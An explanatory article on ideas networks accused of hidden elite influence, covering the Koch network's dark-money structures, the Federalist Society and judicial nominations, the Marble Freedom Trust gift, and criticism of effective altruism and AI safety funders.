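# Backlash against ideas networks accused of hidden elite influence

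## What an ideas network is and what it is accused of

An ideas network is a set of donors, think tanks, training programmes and people placed in positions of influence that works over years to change what elites believe and do. It acts at an earlier stage than a political party seeking votes or an ordinary lobby seeking a particular bill or contract, by trying to influence the theories students learn, the proposals that reach ministers and the staff who prepare ministers' decisions. Such networks exist on the left and on the right. Most of what they do is legal, and they publish a lot of it. Still, reporters citing documents have accused them of secret influence, as have conspiracy theorists who have no documents.

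### The working parts

The best insider description comes from Richard Fink, for many years the top adviser to the American industrialist Charles Koch. *The Structure of Social Change* (Fink, 2012), first published in an earlier version in a magazine for philanthropists in 1996, borrows a model of production from the economist Friedrich Hayek. In the model, the stranded Robinson Crusoe fishes with his hands, but if he saves enough food to take time off and make a net, he can catch more later. Fink thought ideas were produced in the same way. Universities supply the raw material, which is abstract theory that most people cannot follow. Think tanks, research organisations that write about public policy, turn the theory into proposals. Activist groups turn the proposals into demands that citizens understand, and build coalitions behind them.

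He advised other grant-makers to fund every part, because each is weak alone. Academics talk mostly to each other, think tanks measure success in inches of press coverage, and activists compromise too easily.

Fink's model largely leaves out the recruitment and placement of people, which is half of how these networks operate. Training programmes (summer schools, fellowships, student chapters) find promising people early, and placement then gets them into posts where they prepare or make decisions. The website that carried Fink's essay in 2012 was part of this work. It was a careers guide with job and internship listings, run by the Institute for Humane Studies at George Mason University, on whose board Fink sat. His own career covered nearly every stage. He taught economics at George Mason, founded a research centre there with Koch in 1978, co-founded an activist group in 1984, served on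 President Reagan's privatisation commission and later joined the university's governing board.

In a hypothetical ideas network, a donor endows a research centre, where an economist publishes a theory of why licensing rules raise prices. A think tank condenses the theory into twelve pages and a draft bill. A summer school teaches both to students, one of whom goes to work for a legislator. Six years later, the legislator needs a position on the cost of living, and the former student knows which proposal to suggest. Much of the dispute over ideas networks is about whether it matters more that nobody gave an order or that the donor paid for nearly every step.

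### Why they aim at elites and wait for decades

The usual source for the strategy is Hayek's 1949 article *The Intellectuals and Socialism*. Hayek argued that socialism had never begun as a working-class movement. Theorists built it, and then journalists, teachers and other "professional secondhand dealers in ideas" carried it to everyone else. He thought conservatives had wasted their effort trying to reach individual voters directly, while socialists had targeted the intellectuals, whose conversion made general acceptance "almost automatic and irresistible". He also made an observation relevant to placement, that intellectuals usually carry out a policy, whoever directs it, and that decisions on details often settle its net effect.

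The long horizon follows from the same argument. Anyone who wants to influence this year's policy has to sound practical to the people now in power, and so gives up the speculation that might change what counts as practical in twenty years. Hayek wanted people willing to work for ideals with little prospect of early success. The Institute of Economic Affairs (IEA), a free-market think tank in London, sums up the lesson as winning the battle of ideas first, after which politics has a good chance of following.

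Hayek based his argument on his reading of history, though, and measured nothing. Many doctrines have captivated intellectuals without becoming law, and the networks that quote him today are mostly ones that did well, so their success is weak evidence for the method. His article is also less encouraging to donors than its reputation suggests. He pointed out that newspapers with capitalist owners had pushed opinion towards socialism because their staff believed in it, and that attempts to impose orthodoxy from the top may have made this worse. On that view, a donor cannot really buy a conclusion but can find people who already hold it and give them time and a salary. Critics often assume that donors bought the conclusion outright, and the difference matters a good deal when judging whether money corrupted someone's work.

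A strategy like this looks secretive even when the people pursuing it publish constantly. Their intended readers are few, so a pamphlet can be on sale for years without the public hearing of it. Twenty years may pass between a grant and a law, so whoever connects the two feels, with some justification, that they have uncovered something. Persuasion of elites also happens in private. The IEA's leaders, Ralph Harris and Arthur Seldon, held long lunches at their offices for London's opinion-makers. Econlib (2017), drawing on the philosopher Jeremy Shearmur, describes these lunches as a "(closed) public forum".

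Fink published his essay in a magazine to recruit other donors, which makes it hard to call a secret plan. An archive run by Koch's critics later posted it as the key to Koch's method, in KochDocs' *1996 “Structure of Social Change” by Koch Industries Executive VP Richard Fink* (2019). The archive's editors also made the better point that the essay did not disclose part of the strategy, Koch's financing of politicians, whom his advocacy groups then pressed to champion the policies.

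### Five networks

The Koch network began in the 1970s, when Charles Koch and his brother David started building libertarian institutions, mainly to promote low taxes and deregulation. A book review for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, quotes the family's old maxim on publicity: "It is the spouting whale that gets harpooned." The network's activist arm, Americans for Prosperity, claims more than 3.2 million members.

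Conservative and libertarian law students, mainly at Yale and the University of Chicago, founded the Federalist Society in 1982 to challenge what they saw as a liberal orthodoxy in American law schools. It runs debates and chapters for tens of thousands of lawyers and students. Several justices of the US Supreme Court have had ties to it.

Antony Fisher, the British businessman who had founded the IEA on Hayek's advice, set up the Atlas Network in 1981 to help others start similar institutes. It gives grants and training to several hundred free-market think tanks around the world, which remain legally separate from it.

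*The Fabian Society*, the oldest of the five, was founded in London in 1884 to bring about socialism by gradual reform. Its method, called permeation, was to persuade people in existing parties and offices instead of founding a rival party, although it later helped to create the Labour Party. It has only ever had a few thousand members.

The largest funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, and supports research and policy work on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. One of its grantees, the nonprofit Redwood Research, runs on a $36 million grant, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). Much larger sums may follow as AI companies sell shares to the public. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*,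 Chen (2026) suspected that Moskovitz and other funders already hold much of their wealth in AI. If so, that is awkward for them and for anyone who thinks they want to destroy the industry.

### Effective altruism, longtermism and AI safety

The AI safety case involves three things that its critics tend to treat as one. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good with a given amount of time or money. It began around 2009 and grew through universities, philanthropy and online communities. Its early causes included malaria prevention and farm-animal welfare.

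Longtermism is the view, held by some effective altruists, that protecting future generations should be a top priority now. If humanity survives, most of the people who will ever live have not been born yet. A catastrophe that ended humanity would prevent all of those lives, so making one even slightly less likely might outweigh a large benefit today. Opponents reply that nobody can estimate such probabilities well, and that people can use the arithmetic to excuse neglecting those who are suffering now.

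AI safety is a field of research and policy aimed at preventing severe harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control over it. Longtermism is one reason to work on AI safety, but it isn't a necessary one, because for someone who expects the danger within a few years, concern for people already alive is reason enough.

In September 2026, after prominent figures in AI had called for slower development, the Trump administration attacked effective altruism by name. Scribner (2026) reported in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that the Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and that the president's adviser David Sacks spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of linked organisations pushing for regulation. Forlini (2026) wrote in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that critics called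 the attack a distraction from the public's growing concern about AI.

EA has no agreed membership list, which confuses almost every argument about it. For example, eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) noted that many people consider Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, a key figure of the movement's early days, yet he now denies any link. The network's apparent size can therefore depend on who is describing it, since accusers can count everyone who ever took a grant while the accused can disown anyone inconvenient.

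### The four charges

Accusations against all five networks come down to four, and they need different evidence.

**Hidden donors.** Critics claim that people who pay for political or policy work hide their names, so the public cannot judge their motives. Journalists call such funding dark money. Tax filings, leaks and court records can often show who paid, but whether the secrecy did any harm is a separate question.

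**Capture of an institution** means that a university, court or agency has come to serve an outside group instead of the public it answers to. Good evidence would include a donor's veto over appointments, or a change in conduct that the institution's own rules and reasoning cannot explain. A large grant does not prove capture, and neither does a run of decisions that the donor likes, since the institution may have reached them anyway.

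Some ideas networks are accused of **disguised coordination**, in which many groups pose as independent voices while acting on a common plan. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026) is a clear example. It alleges a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown through a "sprawling network" of political committees, philanthropies, research nonprofits and advocacy groups. Shared funders are easy to find but are weak evidence of a common plan, because a donor may have chosen groups that already agreed. Joint drafting, or instructions about what to publish and when, would be much stronger evidence.

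**Infiltration.** Critics say that a network's trainees or grantees take posts in government, the courts or the press and continue to serve the network. Every employer hires people with strong beliefs, and someone has usually trained them. The charge is justified only if the person concealed the tie or put the network's wishes above the duties of the job.

### Where the donor's name drops out

The charge of hidden donors depends on American tax law, which gives different privileges to different types of organization. Most think tanks are 501(c)(3) charities. *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (Chung, 2025) explains that donors to these charities can deduct their gifts, but the charities may not take part in election campaigns and may do only limited lobbying. Under an optional numerical test, a charity that spends $2 million a year may spend up to $250,000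 of it on lobbying without penalty. Nonpartisan research generally does not count as lobbying, so these limits leave think tanks a great deal of freedom.

A 501(c)(4) is a "social welfare" organisation. It may lobby without limit, and it may campaign as long as campaigning is not its primary activity. The Marble Freedom Trust is a 501(c)(4) that received $1.6 billion from a single donor, and it comes up again in the discussion of the Federalist Society.

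Neither type generally has to publish its donors' names. The exception among charities is the private foundation, typically created by one family or company. Its contributors are public under the rules in *Public disclosure and availability of exempt organizations returns and applications*, from the IRS, the US tax authority. A donor who wants to avoid being named can use a donor-advised fund, which is an account at a charity (the "sponsor"). By the IRS definition, the sponsor legally controls the money, but the donor may still advise on where it goes.

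Suppose a fictional donor, Ruth Hale, wants a think tank to make the case against a tax but does not want anyone to connect her with it. She puts $1 million into a donor-advised fund, and the charity that sponsors the fund reports her name to the IRS in confidence. On her advice, the sponsor grants the money to a second charity that specialises in supporting policy research, which grants it to the think tank. Both charities list their grants in public returns, so a reporter can trace the money back to the sponsor. The reporter can't trace it to Hale, because the sponsor has to publish only combined totals for all its accounts, under the rules in the IRS's *Guidance Under Section 6033 Regarding the Reporting Requirements of Exempt Organizations* (2020). The donor-advised fund was enough to hide her name, and the second charity only added a step to the trace. If she had used a private foundation,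 her name and its grants would both be public.

Charities cannot pay for campaigns, so Hale would need a super PAC to sway an election. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited money if it works independently of candidates. It must name its donors, but the original source of the money can stay hidden, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections*. Hale gives her million to a 501(c)(4) for general purposes, and the 501(c)(4) gives it to the super PAC, which truthfully reports the 501(c)(4) as its donor. Since the 2020 rule, even the IRS no longer routinely receives her name.

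The sums that move this way are large. In *Money in Politics Roundup*, written for the Brennan Center, which campaigns for stricter disclosure, Petry (2026) counted at least $1.9 billion of dark money in the 2024 federal races. For the 2026 midterms, Legum (2026), in *$1.4 billion in dark money*, found that nonprofits with secret donors had supplied that amount by about two weeks before election day, more than six times the figure at the same point in 2018. Both totals cover elections, so they would omit Hale's gift to the think tank and don't measure how much anonymous money goes into ideas.

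### Influence and legitimacy

People who attack a network for its influence often object that the influence is not legitimate. Whether the network has influence is a separate question, which depends on whether a law, ruling or appointment would have been different without it. That is hard to establish over twenty years, partly because networks exaggerate their influence to impress donors and their opponents exaggerate it to discredit them.

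Legitimacy can mean that people accept the influence as rightful, which surveys can roughly measure, or that they should accept it. Surveys can't settle the second question, which takes an argument about what citizens are owed, such as whether they have a right to know who paid for a study, or whether a rich person's freedom to fund ideas outweighs the unequal voice it brings. The public may accept an arrangement only because it has never heard of it, or reject a harmless one after reading a false story.

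The three can change independently. A scandal that halved public trust in the Federalist Society would not remove any judges from the bench, because federal judges hold their posts for life. A funder of AI research needs universities and officials who are willing to accept its money and talk to it, and it could lose much of its influence within a year if they decided that the association had become embarrassing.

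## The Koch network and the charge of dark money

Outsiders know about the Koch network's money mainly from tax returns, which list a nonprofit's grants but not its donors and often appear long after the election in which voters could have used them. Reporters could therefore describe in detail how money moved between the network's groups, but they had to guess who gave it and why. Much of the argument since 2010 has been about those guesses.

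### How the money moved

Twice a year the Kochs invited wealthy conservatives to a seminar at a resort. At one in Dana Point, California, in 2015, hundreds of donors spent more than two hours over lunch telling each other how much they would give, according to the Associated Press reporter Bykowicz. So what headlines called "Koch money" came from many people besides the Kochs.

By 2012 much of the Koch network's money went first to Freedom Partners, legally a trade association whose dues-paying members were the donors. A trade association, like a 501(c)(4), can spend on elections without naming its donors. Allen reported in *The Koch Brothers' Secret Bank* that Freedom Partners had about 200 donors, each paying at least $100,000 a year, and had raised $256 million while almost nobody in politics knew it existed.

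Freedom Partners mostly passed the money on. The nonprofit newsroom ProPublica traced almost $264 million that Freedom Partners and a second hub, TC4 Trust, gave to 30 other nonprofits between mid-2011 and October 2012. Almost half went to the Center to Protect Patient Rights, which Sean Noble, a former congressional aide, ran from an Arizona post office box. Noble in turn gave out almost $137 million in grants in 2012, according to ProPublica's *The Dark Money Man* (2014).

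Many of the hubs' grants went to limited companies with names like SLAH, ORRA and TOHE. ProPublica's *Who Controls the Kochs' Political Network* describes how its reporters identified TOHE, to which TC4 Trust had listed a grant of $1,968,500. TOHE was a "disregarded entity", a company that the tax authorities treat as part of the nonprofit that owns it. Such a company files no return of its own, so nobody could look TOHE up. The reporters searched for nonprofits that used the network's usual lawyers, found a veterans' group that seemed likely to own TOHE and waited for its next return. More than a year after the grant, they confirmed that TOHE belonged to Concerned Veterans for America, which had spent most of its money on advertisements about veterans' voting and the national debt.

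Nine of the 12 groups that ProPublica counted in the Koch network were trusts. Under the six trust agreements its reporters examined, a company with undisclosed owners could dismiss the trustee at any time, for any reason.

The filings show that this structure existed and was unusual. ProPublica reviewed returns from more than 100 politically active nonprofits, liberal and conservative, and found such companies only among groups with Koch ties. The filings do not show who was behind the companies or what they were for. The tax lawyer Gregory Colvin suspected "various forms of disguise" but said he was guessing. Other experts, and three conservative operatives who knew the network, thought the main purpose was control.

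Experts have suggested that the Kochs designed their newer groups so that trustees could not defy them, having learned from a dispute at the Cato Institute that a think tank they funded could refuse their requests. The Kochs had long supported Cato, a libertarian think tank. Cato officials alleged that in 2011 the brothers pressed it for "intellectual ammunition" for Americans for Prosperity, their activist group. Cato's chairman, Robert Levy, said that its leaders shared the Kochs' aims but did not want to operate at their direction. The Kochs denied trying to make Cato do their political bidding. The dispute ended in 2012, when Cato adopted a conventional board and its president left.

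Americans for Prosperity was the Koch network's field organisation. It had paid directors and staff in 15 states by 2007 and, by 2015, in 34 states that were home to 80% of the population, according to Scholars Strategy Network's *Making Sense of the Koch Network*. Other groups supplied voter data and courted veterans, young people and Hispanic voters.

### How much money

The usual figure for 2012, at least $407 million raised by 17 groups in the Koch network, comes from an analysis by the Washington Post and the Center for Responsive Politics, which tracks political money. CBS News' *Koch-backed groups raised more than $400 million in 2012* reported their finding that the network had outpaced every other independent group on the right and at least matched the coalitions of labour unions on the left. ProPublica counted more than $383 million in spending by a narrower list of 12 groups. Neither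 total measures what the Kochs themselves gave, which the groups' tax returns do not show.

People have misread the figure for 2016 more often. In January 2015 the network presented donors in Palm Springs with a budget of $889 million. MPR News' *Koch brothers put price tag on 2016* (2015) explained that most of it was for groups that do not identify their donors. But the budget covered two years and included research and education. Bykowicz reported that the two groups most involved in the elections, Americans for Prosperity and a super PAC, planned to spend $325 million of it. The network later cut the total to $750 million, and Gold, a Washington Post reporter, put the share for policy and political campaigns at about $250 million. That is less than a third of the $889 million people remember, though still an enormous amount for a private group.

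### Jane Mayer's reporting

The journalist Jane Mayer did more than anyone to make the Koch brothers notorious. In *Covert Operations*, a *New Yorker* profile, Mayer (2010) described them as waging a war against President Obama. Her central factual claim was that they had quietly given more than $100 million to right-wing causes. She wrote that the family had "repeatedly funded stealth attacks on the federal government".

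Within days of Mayer's article, The Washington Times (2010) objected that there was nothing covert about the Kochs' activities. The paper had a point, since Mayer cites public tax records, and private foundations like the Kochs' have to publish their grants. But "covert" better described what the network was then building than the grants Mayer could add up. TC4 Trust dated from August 2009, and Noble had formed the first of the network's obscure companies in February 2010, six months before the article appeared.

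Her book *Dark Money* (2016) extended the story to other rich conservative families and several decades. The historian Nancy MacLean later told a related story in *Democracy in Chains*. In *Inside the Koch Brothers' Empire*, the Sierra Club, an environmental group and opponent of the Kochs, took from *Dark Money* that they had campaigned "to remake American democracy in their own images". Grant records are much less helpful for judging claims like this, which are about motive and effect. They can show that the Kochs paid groups that fought health-care reform, but not that the opposition would have been small without the money.

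Defenders thought the coverage had come close to a conspiracy theory. The Washington Examiner's *The Paranoid Style in Liberal Politics* complained that liberals blamed the Koch brothers for everything from pollution to the Tea Party, the conservative protest movement of the Obama years, until they resembled a monster, the "Kochtopus". This was a fair description of the looser commentary, but it did not address who paid for the advertisements.

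### The California case

In California, state investigators traced one set of political donations from the first solicitation to the last cheque. Californians voted in November 2012 on Proposition 30, a tax rise backed by Governor Jerry Brown, and Proposition 32, which would have limited the political power of unions. Tony Russo, a Republican fundraiser, told people who opposed Proposition 30 and supported Proposition 32 that they could give either to the Small Business Action Committee, a campaign committee that would name them, or to Americans for Job Security, a Virginia nonprofit. The nonprofit would run "issue" advertisements, which discussed the subject without asking for a vote, and would not have to name its donors. By October it had raised $29 million from 150 donors.

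Then election day came close enough that, on the lawyers' reading of the rules, such advertisements might count as campaigning. The Virginia group had to find another use for what was left. The settlement, which the state regulator's chief of enforcement reported in Winuk (2014), in *In the Matter of Americans for Responsible Leadership*, records what happened next:

- Between 10 September and 19 October, Americans for Job Security sent $24.55 million to Noble's Center to Protect Patient Rights, with no instructions on how to spend it.
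- On 11 September the Center sent about $7 million to the American Future Fund in Iowa, which gave $4.08 million to a California committee supporting Proposition 32.
- On 12 and 15 October the Center sent $18 million to Americans for Responsible Leadership, another Arizona nonprofit, and recommended the Small Business Action Committee as a cause.
- On 15 October Americans for Responsible Leadership gave that committee $11 million and reported itself as the source.

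Only the later steps broke the law, because the Center should have appeared as the source of both contributions. The first transfer, which separated the money from its donors' names, was legal because it came without instructions. Everyone involved could hope that the money would reach California as long as nobody required it. In October 2013, the two Arizona groups agreed to pay $1 million, and the state demanded the $15 million from the committees that had received it. The state did not get the donors' names. The Los Angeles Times article *Big penalties but limited disclosure in secret campaign donor case* (2013) called this a setback for officials, and Ann Ravel, who chaired the regulator, said that the state needed stronger laws. The donors did not get the results they wanted either, because the committee lost on both propositions.

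*FPPC Announces Record Settlement in $11 Million Arizona Contribution Case*, a press release from the regulator, the Fair Political Practices Commission, placed both nonprofits in the "Koch Brothers' Network". The settlement never mentions the brothers, and it calls the failure to disclose "inadvertent, or at worst negligent". Before the settlement, Koch Industries denied giving to any group with the intent of affecting either proposition, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disclosure by Arizona nonprofit shows ties to Koch brothers* (2012). The following year, a television interviewer suggested that the Kochs were among those responsible for the money. Ravel answered that "it was not the Koch brothers", according to Talking Points Memo's *Official*. She named Eli Broad, a Los Angeles billionaire whom people had identified from a badly redacted list.

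A later disclosure named more donors. Bloomberg Government's *Adelson, Thiel Among Givers to GOP Group Forced to Reveal Donors* reported in 2019 that the financier Charles Schwab had given Americans for Job Security more than $12 million, and that Broad, a major Democratic donor, had also contributed. It also cited election filings that traced the Center's funding to contributions first made at a Koch donor retreat. The Center was therefore part of the Koch network, but on the evidence the California money came from other people. Headlines about "Koch money" in California correctly identified the network that handled the money but not the donors.

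### "Un-American"

In 2014 Harry Reid, the Democratic majority leader in the Senate, made the Koch brothers a campaign theme. He attacked them in floor speeches and called them "un-American". A news report reposted as *The political network led by the Koch brothers aims to* (2015) was still repeating the phrase a year later. No document could prove or disprove that label, but tax returns had already documented his more specific complaint that a few rich people were spending heavily against Democrats through groups that hid their donors. Reid's speeches publicized the charge without adding evidence for it, and made it easier for the Kochs' supporters to dismiss all of it as electioneering.

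### The George Mason agreements

George Mason University, a public university in Virginia, received nearly $100 million from Charles Koch and his foundation between 2005 and 2015, by Bethany Letiecq's estimate in *George Mason University's Donor Problem and the Fight for Transparency*, published by the American Association of University Professors (AAUP). Letiecq, who led the AAUP's campus chapter, dates the faculty's first inquiry to 2011, after colleagues read Mayer's article. For years administrators told them that donors had no say in appointments, and in 2014 the university's president, Ángel Cabrera, wrote that "academic freedom is never for sale."

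In April 2018, while a student group's lawsuit was in court, the university released agreements it had accepted between 2003 and 2011. According to CBS News' *Documents show ties between Kochs and university*, the Koch Foundation had paid for professors at the Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank on the campus. Donors named two members of the five-person committee that chose each professor. The foundation had similar rights over advisory boards, which could recommend dismissing a professor who did not meet standards. Cabrera told staff that the donors had never had control, and that all but the earliest agreement left the final decision on appointments to the university's procedures. He also admitted that the agreements "fall short" of the academic independence he expected of any gift.

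John Hardin, the foundation's director of university relations, called reports that donors had a say in hiring or firing "not accurate". In *Statement from John Hardin Regarding the Recent Press Surrounding the Expired Grants*, Hardin (2018) argued that the grants had helped build a highly ranked economics department, and that the foundation had rewritten its agreements after similar criticism of a 2008 grant to Florida State University. He accused activists of trying to silence research they disliked.

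Hardin's denial is hard to accept as worded, because two of the five seats on a hiring committee gave the donors a say in hiring. Two seats did not amount to a veto, and nobody has produced a case in which the donors' two members got someone appointed whom the other three would have rejected. The agreements show that the university gave a donor a formal role and that its administrators' assurances were wrong, but not that the role changed who was hired.

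In *A Closer Look at GMU's Review of Gift Agreements* (2018), UnKoch My Campus, an activist group that campaigns against donor influence, quotes the stated purpose of one Mercatus chair, whose name the university had blacked out. The holder was to increase "understanding and acceptance" of free-market economics and to "expand public support" for its principles. Most economists who doubted those principles would not apply, so a donor who can write the job description hardly needs a vote on the committee that fills the post. A university can reasonably employ people to study whether markets work, but this chair's stated purpose assumed that they do.

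Other donors had such terms too. An internal review found 44 potential violations in 29 of 314 agreements. One agreement gave donors a place on the search committee for a post on Islam and globalisation. The review excluded Mercatus because it was a separate organisation. New rules followed in 2019, and the Koch Foundation began to publish its multi-year university agreements, according to CBS News' *George Mason Tightens Donor Rules After Uproar Over Koch*. The students still lost their case when the Virginia Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the private foundation holding the university's gift records did not have to disclose them, as The Conversation's *Why some public universities get to keep their donors secret* reported.

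### Koch's defence

Charles Koch has denied running a secret operation. "This isn't some secret cabal," he told donors before the 2016 election, as quoted in BuzzFeed's *The Koch Network Has Already Spent $400 Million In Run Up To*. He urged them to be open about their beliefs, since the attacks had not hurt him. He told a Wichita newspaper that if he did everything people attributed to him he would be "a very busy boy", and that he and his brother did not run Americans for Prosperity day to day. Gold heard him tell donors that he accepted politics "reluctantly", as "just one piece" of a larger effort to spread free-market ideas.

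Koch also said that his political gifts went to candidates or political committees and that his gifts to his foundations were public. Blumenthal, writing for the Huffington Post, easily found disclosed gifts of more than $580,000 to federal candidates, parties and committees since 1997, and $5 million to the network's super PAC in 2014. But three of the network's hubs, none of which named its donors, had by then distributed more than $450 million. Koch may have described his own gifts accurately, but he did not address the groups that the charge was about.

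A better defence of the secrecy is that donors to unpopular causes may face retaliation. Americans for Prosperity's sister foundation made that argument to the US Supreme Court and won, in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021). The argument is more convincing for small donors than for billionaires, and it is hard to reconcile with Koch's remark that publicity had done him no harm.

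### From shadow party to Stand Together

Political scientists have been more interested in how the network is organised than in the hidden names behind it. *The Koch Network and Republican Party Extremism* (Skocpol and Hertel-Fernandez, 2016) described a network that coordinates funders, thinkers, issue advocates and voter outreach to pull the Republican Party sharply to the right. The Scholars Strategy Network's brief, from a Harvard research group, also argued that the Koch network had come to parallel, rival and "leverage" the party so that Republicans would carry out its agenda once in office. The Koch network was in effect a shadow party, with its own staff, data and programme, though it ran no candidates.

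The researchers behind the brief are also sceptical of charts that trace donations, which miss secret money and include both old conservative institutions that got a modest Koch grant and front groups that existed only to buy advertisements. They instead counted the lasting organisations that the Kochs and their associates controlled, which is a sounder method and needs no donor list. The Democracy Alliance, a group of rich liberals, also pools its members' giving. Hertel-Fernandez, Skocpol and Sclar (2022) compared it with the Koch network in *When Political Mega-Donors Join Forces*, arguing that studies of individual billionaires miss what such groups do together.

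Even if the network had acted as a shadow party, it soon lost much of its influence over the Republican Party. It declined to back Donald Trump in 2016, and he won anyway. In 2019 the network took the name Stand Together and gave more prominence to poverty, addiction and criminal justice. The next year, in *Believe in People*, written with the network's chief executive, Brian Hooks, Koch regretted the network's partisanship and the division it had encouraged. The retreat from elections did not last. The political arm of Americans for Prosperity endorsed Nikki Haley against Trump for the 2024 Republican nomination, then stopped spending on her campaign after she lost her home state of South Carolina.

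Since Trump returned to office, Republicans have kept the parts of the Koch programme that they already wanted. Americans for Prosperity campaigned in 2025 to extend his 2017 tax cuts, and Congress did so that July. On tariffs and immigration, the party has rejected the open markets that Koch has long favoured.

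## The Federalist Society and the charge of captured courts

Critics of the Koch network mostly asked who was funding it, but critics of the Federalist Society also claim that the money bought a large part of the federal judiciary. In May 2020 Senate Democrats published *Captured Courts*, a 54-page report that Senator Sheldon Whitehouse of Rhode Island compiled with a party committee. They accused "groups like the Federalist Society" of using anonymous money to win in court what they could not win in Congress. Whitehouse has since extended the argument in a long series of Senate speeches called "The Scheme".

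The charge concerns a chain of people and groups linking the Society's student members to Supreme Court rulings, because the Society itself does not nominate judges, buy advertisements for them or argue cases.

### From law school to the Supreme Court

First-year law students who join a Federalist Society chapter meet professors and lawyers who can recommend them later. Some members go on to clerkships, usually year-long jobs helping a judge research and draft opinions, and clerks often become government lawyers, professors and eventually candidates for judgeships. None of this is secret, and liberal judges also hire through their own networks.

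The next step depended heavily on Leonard Leo, who advised Republican presidents on which candidates to nominate. He was the Society's executive vice president for many years and now co-chairs its board. In 2016 many conservatives distrusted Donald Trump, who reassured them by publishing lists of people he would consider for the Supreme Court. Leo and the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, helped draw up the names. Trump told a radio interviewer that his judges would be "all picked by the Federalist Society". Leo was involved in choosing all three justices Trump appointed in his first term.

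An updated edition of Senate Democrats' report *Captured Courts* (2021) found that 86% of Trump's nominees to the Supreme Court and the appeals courts belonged to the Society. Ambitious conservative lawyers routinely join the Society, so the percentage would be high even if the Society had no say in nominations. Trump's published lists and Leo's role as adviser are better evidence of influence.

Once Trump had named a candidate, allied groups campaigned for confirmation. The most important was the Judicial Crisis Network, a 501(c)(4) linked to Leo. It advertised against Merrick Garland, whom President Obama nominated in 2016, and then for Trump's nominees. Its tax returns showed single contributions of about $17 million in each of two years, without the donors' names. Whitehouse has repeatedly asked whether the donors had business before the Court, but the returns don't include that information.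 Secrecy is hardest to defend at this stage of the process because the advertisements urged the public to press senators about a lifetime appointment.

Groups linked to Leo raised more than $600 million between 2014 and 2020, according to tax records examined by ProPublica. Their donors included the hedge fund billionaire Paul Singer, the property magnate Harlan Crow and the Koch family. Senate Democrats put the dark money behind "court capture" at $250 million to $400 million. The two totals cover different things, and neither shows how much it cost to get any particular judge confirmed.

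The last link is the cases themselves, in which people and groups who are not parties may file written arguments called amicus briefs. Whitehouse found that the same few foundations often funded many of the groups that filed on one side, although the groups appeared before the Court separately. At Amy Coney Barrett's confirmation hearing in October 2020, he quoted an internal memo from one such funder, the Bradley Foundation, on the importance of being able to "orchestrate" briefs. The memo is evidence of planning as well as shared funding. ProPublica later examined money from nonprofits aligned with Leo in connection with another case, about a Colorado web designer who refused to work for same-sex couples.

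Even coordinated briefs may not have changed any votes, because judges who had spent decades debating these questions with other conservatives had probably heard the arguments before. *Captured Courts* also counts more than 80 "partisan" Supreme Court decisions that, in the Democrats' view, rewrote the law in favour of the rich and powerful. But the justices' long-held legal views would explain many of these results, and a fair count would have to include the cases the donors lost.

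Scott Walter, who runs the conservative Capital Research Center, complained in Senate testimony that *Captured Courts* barely mentioned the "massive, interlocking web" of liberal donors and nonprofits. He was right that anyone relying on the report would get a lopsided picture of money in politics, but the existence of liberal dark money does not make conservative dark money any more transparent.

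### The Marble Freedom Trust

In August 2022 the New York Times reported that Barre Seid, a 90-year-old Chicago manufacturer who avoided publicity, had given $1.6 billion to a nonprofit run by Leo. *Inside The Right’s Historic Billion-Dollar Dark Money Transfer* (Perez, Kroll and Elliott, 2022), a joint investigation by the Lever and ProPublica, called it the largest known donation to a political advocacy group in American history. Seid's name would probably have stayed secret if a source had not given the reporters documents.

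Seid, who owned the electrical equipment maker Tripp Lite, gave his shares in the company to the Marble Freedom Trust, a 501(c)(4) created in April 2020. On one company filing, someone had crossed out Seid's typed name as an officer and handwritten Leo's, according to the excerpt of the investigation on Election Law Blog. In March 2021 Leo also replaced Seid as a director of a Canadian subsidiary. Later that month Eaton, a large public company, bought Tripp Lite for $1.65 billion, and the trust kept the proceeds.

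The order of these steps saved a lot of tax. The estimates here assume, for simplicity, that Seid owned the whole company, that his shares had originally cost him nothing and that no state tax applied. If he had sold the company himself, he would have owed 23.8% of the gain in federal tax, combining a 20% capital gains tax with a 3.8% tax on investment income. On $1.65 billion that comes to about $393 million, leaving roughly $1.26 billion to give away. If he had given the shares to a relative instead, he would have owed gift tax at 40%, or about $640 million on the $1.6 billion that the trust received.

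| What Seid could have done | Federal tax on him | Limits on the recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Sell the company, then give the trust cash | about $393 million | The same as for the actual gift |
| Give the shares to a super PAC | about $393 million | Must name its donors |
| Give the shares to a relative | about $640 million | None |
| Give the shares to a 501(c)(3) charity | none | No election campaigning, limited lobbying |
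| Give the shares to the trust, as he did | none | Campaigning cannot be its primary activity |

Adding the two sums together would be wrong, although both appear in accounts of the gift. A donor determined to fund Leo's trust could have sold the company first and given cash, and would then have owed capital gains tax but no gift tax. The better estimate of what the arrangement saved is therefore $393 million, though this is uncertain because Seid might have kept the company until he died, and his estate would then have faced a 40% tax.

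Each step was lawful in itself. The tax code does not normally treat a gift of shares as a sale, so Seid had no gain to report. He received no charitable deduction, but he avoided tax on the appreciation, as Ellen Aprill, a tax professor at Loyola Marymount University, explained to ProPublica. The trust took over Seid's original cost for the shares, and with it the untaxed gain, but as a tax-exempt body it generally owed no tax when it sold them.

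If the trust, a 501(c)(4), spent money on elections, it would owe tax on the smaller of its political spending and its net investment income for that year. Arnold & Porter's *Donations of Appreciated Stock to Social Welfare and Political Organizations* (2016), a law firm's newsletter for wealthy clients, therefore recommended selling donated shares the year before any political activity. Timing also mattered for Seid, because courts can hold a donor liable for tax if he gives shares away once their sale is practically certain. The IRS has not publicly challenged the gift, though audits are confidential.

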